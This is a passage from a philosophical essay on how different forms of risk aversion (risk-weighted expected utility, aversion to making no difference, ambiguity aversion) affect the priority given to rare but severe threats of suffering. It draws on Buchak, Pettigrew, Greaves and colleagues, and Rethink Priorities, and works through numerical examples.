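But the argument supports only part of the case that threats dominate. It weighs the number of victims against probability while holding the severity of their suffering equal, so it doesn't support the claim that threats matter more because each victim would suffer more. Much of the case depended on that claim. The argument also concerns people who exist whatever we do, so it fits a threat to torture existing animals better than a threat to create suffering minds. Those minds would otherwise never exist, so they have no risk to compare.

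A person can accept Kowalczyk's conclusion and still doubt particular applications of it. Kowalczyk imagines a reliable expert who says that a donation has a one in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be wrong by one in 100 quadrillion in either direction, the expected number of lives saved is between 0.25 and 2.25, and the donor can't tell whether saving one life for certain would be better. Estimates of *p* are far rougher than this. An error of one in a billion makes no practical difference if *p* is around 1%, but it would make a *p* of one in 10^20 indistinguishable from zero.

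## How risk aversion changes the weight of rare threats

People call themselves risk-averse for different reasons, which can lead them to opposite decisions about the same safeguard against threats. One donor won't pay for it because the money will almost certainly achieve nothing. Another pays for the same reason people insure their houses, because the disaster would be so bad if it came. A third won't pay because nobody knows how likely the disaster is.

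### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher, Sheila, who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit a nature reserve where she is sure to see 49, or another where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. The second has the higher expected value, but choosing the first seems quite reasonable.

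*Revisiting Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2020) defends risk-weighted expected utility against critics who think that only people who maximise expected utility are rational. To apply the theory, we start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement multiplied by *r*(*x*). Here *x* is the probability of doing at least that well, and *r* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk and rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does. Expected value multiplies each improvement by *x* itself. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², a 50% chance of 100 species is worth 25 species to that person, rather than 50.

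Now take a loss *L* with probability *p*, and otherwise nothing. The worst outcome is −*L*, and the chance of avoiding it is 1 − *p*, so the gamble is worth

−*L* + *r*(1 − *p*)*L* = −*L*[1 − *r*(1 − *p*)].

The expression in brackets is the weight of the loss. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², it equals 2*p* − *p*².

| Probability of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 1.5 |
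| 10% | 19% | 1.9 |
| One in a million | About two in a million | 2 |

This attitude strengthens the case for taking rare threats seriously. A certain harm keeps its weight of 1, while the weight of the rare threat doubles. A one-in-a-million threat is then as bad as one certain victim if it would harm 500,000 people instead of a million.

Risk aversion changes the comparison with incidental suffering much less, because incidental suffering is also uncertain. Suppose the future will contain executed threats, incidental suffering or neither, and that executed threats would be the worst of the three. If incidental suffering has a probability of 10%, its weight is multiplied by 1.9, while the weight of a rare threat doubles. The break-even probability for threats in the earlier example therefore falls only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,050. If incidental suffering were 90% likely, its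 weight would be multiplied by only 1.1, so the relative weight of threats would rise much more.

The factor of two also depends on the choice of *r*. Suppose Sheila's function is 1 − √(1 − *x*) instead. She now values the 50% chance of 100 species at 29, so she is slightly bolder about coin flips than she was under *x*². But she gives a one in a million loss a weight of one in 1,000, which is 500 times more than under *x*². So we can't infer how much weight someone gives to remote disasters from their attitude to ordinary gambles. However, a function that is risk-averse throughout never gives the worst outcome less weight than its probability, so this kind of risk aversion can't help the sceptic.

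Two arguments would limit the extra weight that risk aversion gives to rare threats. First, Snowden (2019) argues in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when they choose for others, which would remove the extra weight altogether. Second, Buchak's rule respects stochastic dominance, so a risk-averse person who follows it must choose the option with higher expected value whenever background uncertainty makes that option dominant. Tarsney (2018) shows in *Exceeding Expectations* that background uncertainty often does this.

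### Pettigrew on extinction

Pettigrew applies Buchak's rule to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that secure a long and good future. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a charity that makes human extinction less likely, or give to one that works towards a painless end to humanity. Either gift changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other possible futures become more or less likely in proportion. He counts a year of extremely happy human life as one unit of value.

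| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | One in 100,000 | About 3 in 100 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | One in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction clearly has the highest expected value, and the gift adds about a billion units. With *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, the order reverses, and the charity that works towards extinction ranks above doing nothing. This is a moderate degree of risk aversion, at which Sheila would value a 50% chance of 100 species at about 35.

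Risk aversion reverses the order mostly by discounting an unlikely good outcome, and only slightly by increasing concern about an unlikely bad one. The long miserable future gets a weight 1.5 times its probability, while the long happy future gets less than 1% of its probability.

Executed threats could be one cause of a long miserable future. But someone who cares only about suffering has no wonderful future to discount, and this level of risk aversion raises the weight they give a rare threat by just 50%. It makes far more difference to people who accept the danger of threats for the sake of an improbable, very good future.

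The result also depends on Pettigrew's assumption that the worst future is as bad as the best one is good. If art, science and other achievements made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times better, the donor with *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5 would go back to preventing extinction. With a slightly more risk-averse function, *x*^1.6, that future would have to be more than eight times better. Changing the initial probability of extinction does not change the order.

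Pettigrew then argues that even a donor who is not risk-averse may have to choose as if they were. He imagines a climber leading eight people roped together. She must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would rather turn back, although all agree about the odds and how bad an injury would be. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, a donor whose choice affects them all should be cautious on their behalf.

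In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think the climber's duty has a simpler explanation: she shouldn't expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a consenting patient, even without knowing how cautious the patient is in general.

They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist, and so which attitudes to risk there will be. Suppose a woman can have a child now, who will be either very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can wait and have a different child, who will certainly be fairly satisfied and will grow up to love risk. Whichever she does, she should have done the other, because the cautious child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run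 future* raises the related problem that no known principle for combining people's attitudes to risk both works when different people exist in different outcomes and respects those attitudes when the population is fixed.

Their practical objection bears most directly on threats. Whatever one's attitude to risk, it is better to reduce the probability of a miserable future by making good or middling futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They suggest working on dangers such as permanent totalitarianism and war. Preventing large threats would be the same kind of work. They also say that humanity is very unlikely to end itself voluntarily, and that violent ways of ending it could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew doesn't endorse the conclusion. He says he doesn't know what we should make of his arguments and hopes they won't change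 where anyone donates.

### Aversion to making no difference

Home insurance reduces a household's risk because it pays out when the household would otherwise be ruined. As an investment, though, the policy is a gamble that nearly always loses money. Similarly, a donation to prevent rare threats makes the world safer, but the donation will almost certainly turn out to have made no difference.

Suppose a donation lowers the probability of a loss *L* by *δ*, or one in a billion. If we apply *r*(*x*) = *x*² to the state of the world, the weight of the loss falls by about 2*δ*, or two in a billion. A person with difference-making risk aversion applies the same function to what the donation achieves. With probability *δ*, the donation prevents *L* rather than achieving nothing, so preventing *L* gets a weight of *r*(*δ*) = *δ*², or one in a billion billion.

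| What the donor cares about | Victims the threat must have before preventing it matches sparing one person for certain |
|---|---|
| Expected disvalue | 1 billion |
| The state of the world, with *r*(*x*) = *x*² | 500 million |
| The difference made, with *r*(*x*) = *x*² | 10^18 |

The last donor will nearly always choose the safer project. The donors differ even more when a donation has a slight chance of doing harm. Suppose it has a two in a billion chance of preventing an executed threat and a one in a billion chance of causing an equally bad one. The donation lowers expected disvalue, and a donor who focuses on the worst states of the world would also favor it. But the difference-making donor gives the possible harm a weight of about two in a billion and the possible benefit a weight of only four in a billion billion, and so would rather do nothing.

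Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, by Laura Duffy, compares real and hypothetical projects under several attitudes to risk. It includes two kinds of project to reduce existential risk. The riskier kind has a higher expected benefit but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. In the results below, a score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent, and a score of −3 means at least 1,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

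| Project | Expected value | Extra weight on the worst outcomes | Difference-making risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier project against existential risk, with long-lasting effects | 5 | 4 | −5 |
| Safer project against existential risk, with long-lasting effects | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns for cage-free hens | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier project ranks best of the four in the first two columns and worst in the last. According to Duffy, a little risk aversion is enough to reject such projects. Suppose someone can either save 10 people for certain or gamble on saving 1,000, and will gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3%. By expected value, a 1% chance would be enough. Someone this risk-averse wouldn't want to fund any of the existential-risk projects in the comparison.

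The models don't cover suffering risks, and many of their inputs are guesses. A project to prevent rarely executed threats would probably resemble the riskier project more than the safer one, because it has a small chance of making a difference and it isn't always clear whether it would help or do harm.

### Whether the attitude is benevolent

Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence, by which they mean wanting the world to be better. In one of their examples, adapted here to suffering, a coin flip determines how many people suffer, and a donor can fund one of two projects.

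| Number of victims | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Donor does nothing | 20 | 30 |
| Project A | 10 | 20 |
| Project B | 20 | 9 |

Without help, there would be either 20 or 30 victims, with equal chances. With Project A there would be 10 or 20, and with Project B, 20 or 9. Anyone who cares only about the number of victims should prefer B. But A is certain to spare 10 people, while B has an equal chance of sparing 21 or none. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², the difference-making donor values B at about 5 people spared and A at 10, and so chooses A.

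A second example involves two donors, Rio and Renzo. Each can choose a safe project, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The two risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. If both donors choose the risky project, they are certain to save four lives between them and do no harm. If each is averse enough to making no difference, both choose the safe project, which still saves four lives in total but does the harm twice. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat, and they blame the donors' preferences for it, since neither donor is mistaken about the facts.

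The donors could avoid the problem by caring about the difference they make together. They would then give much more weight to reducing threats. The illustrative $100 million programme would cut *p* from 1% to 0.9%. Someone who judges it as a whole with *r*(*x*) = *x*² gives its success a weight of one in a million. If a million people each judge their own $100 donation, the weights add up to only one in a trillion. But once donors think of themselves as a group, it is hard to say why the group should include only the people who fund one programme. If it includes everyone whose actions affect the outcome, caring about the difference the group makes starts to look like ordinary concern for the world.

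Greaves and colleagues suspect that many people with this attitude want their own lives to be meaningful. They imagine Jon, who hopes that a landslide is severe because he would then save six people instead of two, even though 14 others would die instead of one. Few people would admire that wish. But the attitude need not be self-regarding. Someone might object when a stranger's foundation drops a reliable health programme to fund a project that will almost certainly achieve nothing, even though keeping the programme would add no meaning to the objector's own life. Perhaps it matters morally that help reaches somebody. This would be a reason to value safer projects, but it wouldn't show that choosing them leads to less suffering.

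### Aversion to unknown probabilities

Greaves and colleagues also discuss ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unclear. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on.

One way to represent this attitude is to consider a range of probabilities, as with the imprecise credences described earlier, and give extra weight to the one that makes an option look worst. The effect on threats depends on what we want to improve in the worst case. Suppose a threat would harm a trillion people if carried out, and its probability could be anywhere from one in a billion to 1%. One programme would cut that probability by a tenth, whatever it is, while another would spare 10,000 people for certain.

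| Expected number of people spared | If the probability is one in a billion | If it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Programme against the threat | 100 | 1 billion |
| Safe project | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Two people can agree on every figure in the table and be equally averse to ambiguity, yet fund different projects. Someone who is very averse to ambiguity about the state of the world will focus on the 1% estimate, because expected suffering is greatest there, and will fund the programme. If the ambiguity they dislike is about their own impact, they will focus on the one in a billion estimate, where the programme does least, and fund the safe project.

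Rethink Priorities' models represent ambiguity aversion by giving extra weight to low estimates of what each project achieves. When this aversion is strong, the score of the riskier project to reduce existential risk falls from 4 to −4, even when the model also gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. The safer project stays at 3 because it is more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire. So ambiguity aversion can still support work on unlikely disasters if people understand the effects of that work well enough.

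Aversion to ambiguity about one's own impact can also lead donors to do less good collectively. Suppose two donors can each bet on either urn, one on black and the other on red. A win on the known urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the unknown urn saves 11. One ball is drawn from each urn, so if both donors bet on the same urn, exactly one of them will win. They would be certain to save 11 lives if both chose the unknown urn, but if they dislike ambiguity enough, both will choose the known one and save 10.

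The safe project may be less well understood than it appears. Greaves and colleagues note that health programmes also have very uncertain effects on the more distant future. We may know how many people a project will spare this year without knowing how it will affect population growth, farming or politics over the next few centuries. A donor who counts those effects can't avoid ambiguity by choosing a project with good short-term evidence.

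### From a large expected loss to a reason to act

Even a donor who simply minimises expected suffering needs to know how much they can reduce each source of suffering, as well as which source is largest. The expected disvalue of executed threats is *pL*, but the value of an act depends on how much it changes *p* or *L*. If nothing we can do affects either, a large *pL* gives us no reason to spend money on threats.

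Suppose the expected suffering from executed threats is ten times the expected incidental suffering. If one project can prevent 0.01% of the suffering from threats, and another at the same cost can prevent 1% of incidental suffering, the second prevents ten times as much. So even if executed threats dominate expected suffering, a donor could do more good by funding work on farming or the treatment of digital minds, if the suffering there is more neglected and easier to reduce.

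The same calculation should include the chance that the act backfires. If an act prevents a loss *L* with probability *δ* and causes a loss *H* with probability *ε*, it lowers expected disvalue only when *δL* is greater than *εH*. An act that is ten times as likely to help as to harm still makes things worse in expectation if the harm would be twenty times as bad as the loss it might prevent. When *δ* is one in a billion, it is very hard to know whether *ε* is smaller.

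Defences against threats can easily backfire. Bob's own button raised his loss from $10,000 to $11,000 if Alice went ahead anyway, so it lowers his expected loss only if it makes her at least about 9% less likely to go ahead. Public policies of refusing to give in to threats and published research on threats carry similar risks.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues that people who create risks for others need a better justification than a larger expected benefit to someone else. In his example, getting an injured person to hospital can justify driving fast and putting pedestrians in slightly more danger, but giving a passenger more pleasure can't. Preventing threats is closer to the hospital case, because the aim is to prevent suffering. But a defence that might provoke an attack also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and on Knutsson's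 view this counts against it even if its expected benefits slightly outweigh its expected harms.

He therefore looks for measures that reduce one risk without increasing another, and suggests that preventing conflicts may help in many ways. Discouraging ideas that favour revenge or carrying out threats could also help, since such ideas probably make astronomical suffering more likely. Neither kind of work requires a precise estimate of *p*. A project that helps hostile powers settle disputes peacefully would reduce the chance of executed threats if that chance is substantial, and could prevent a war even if it isn't.
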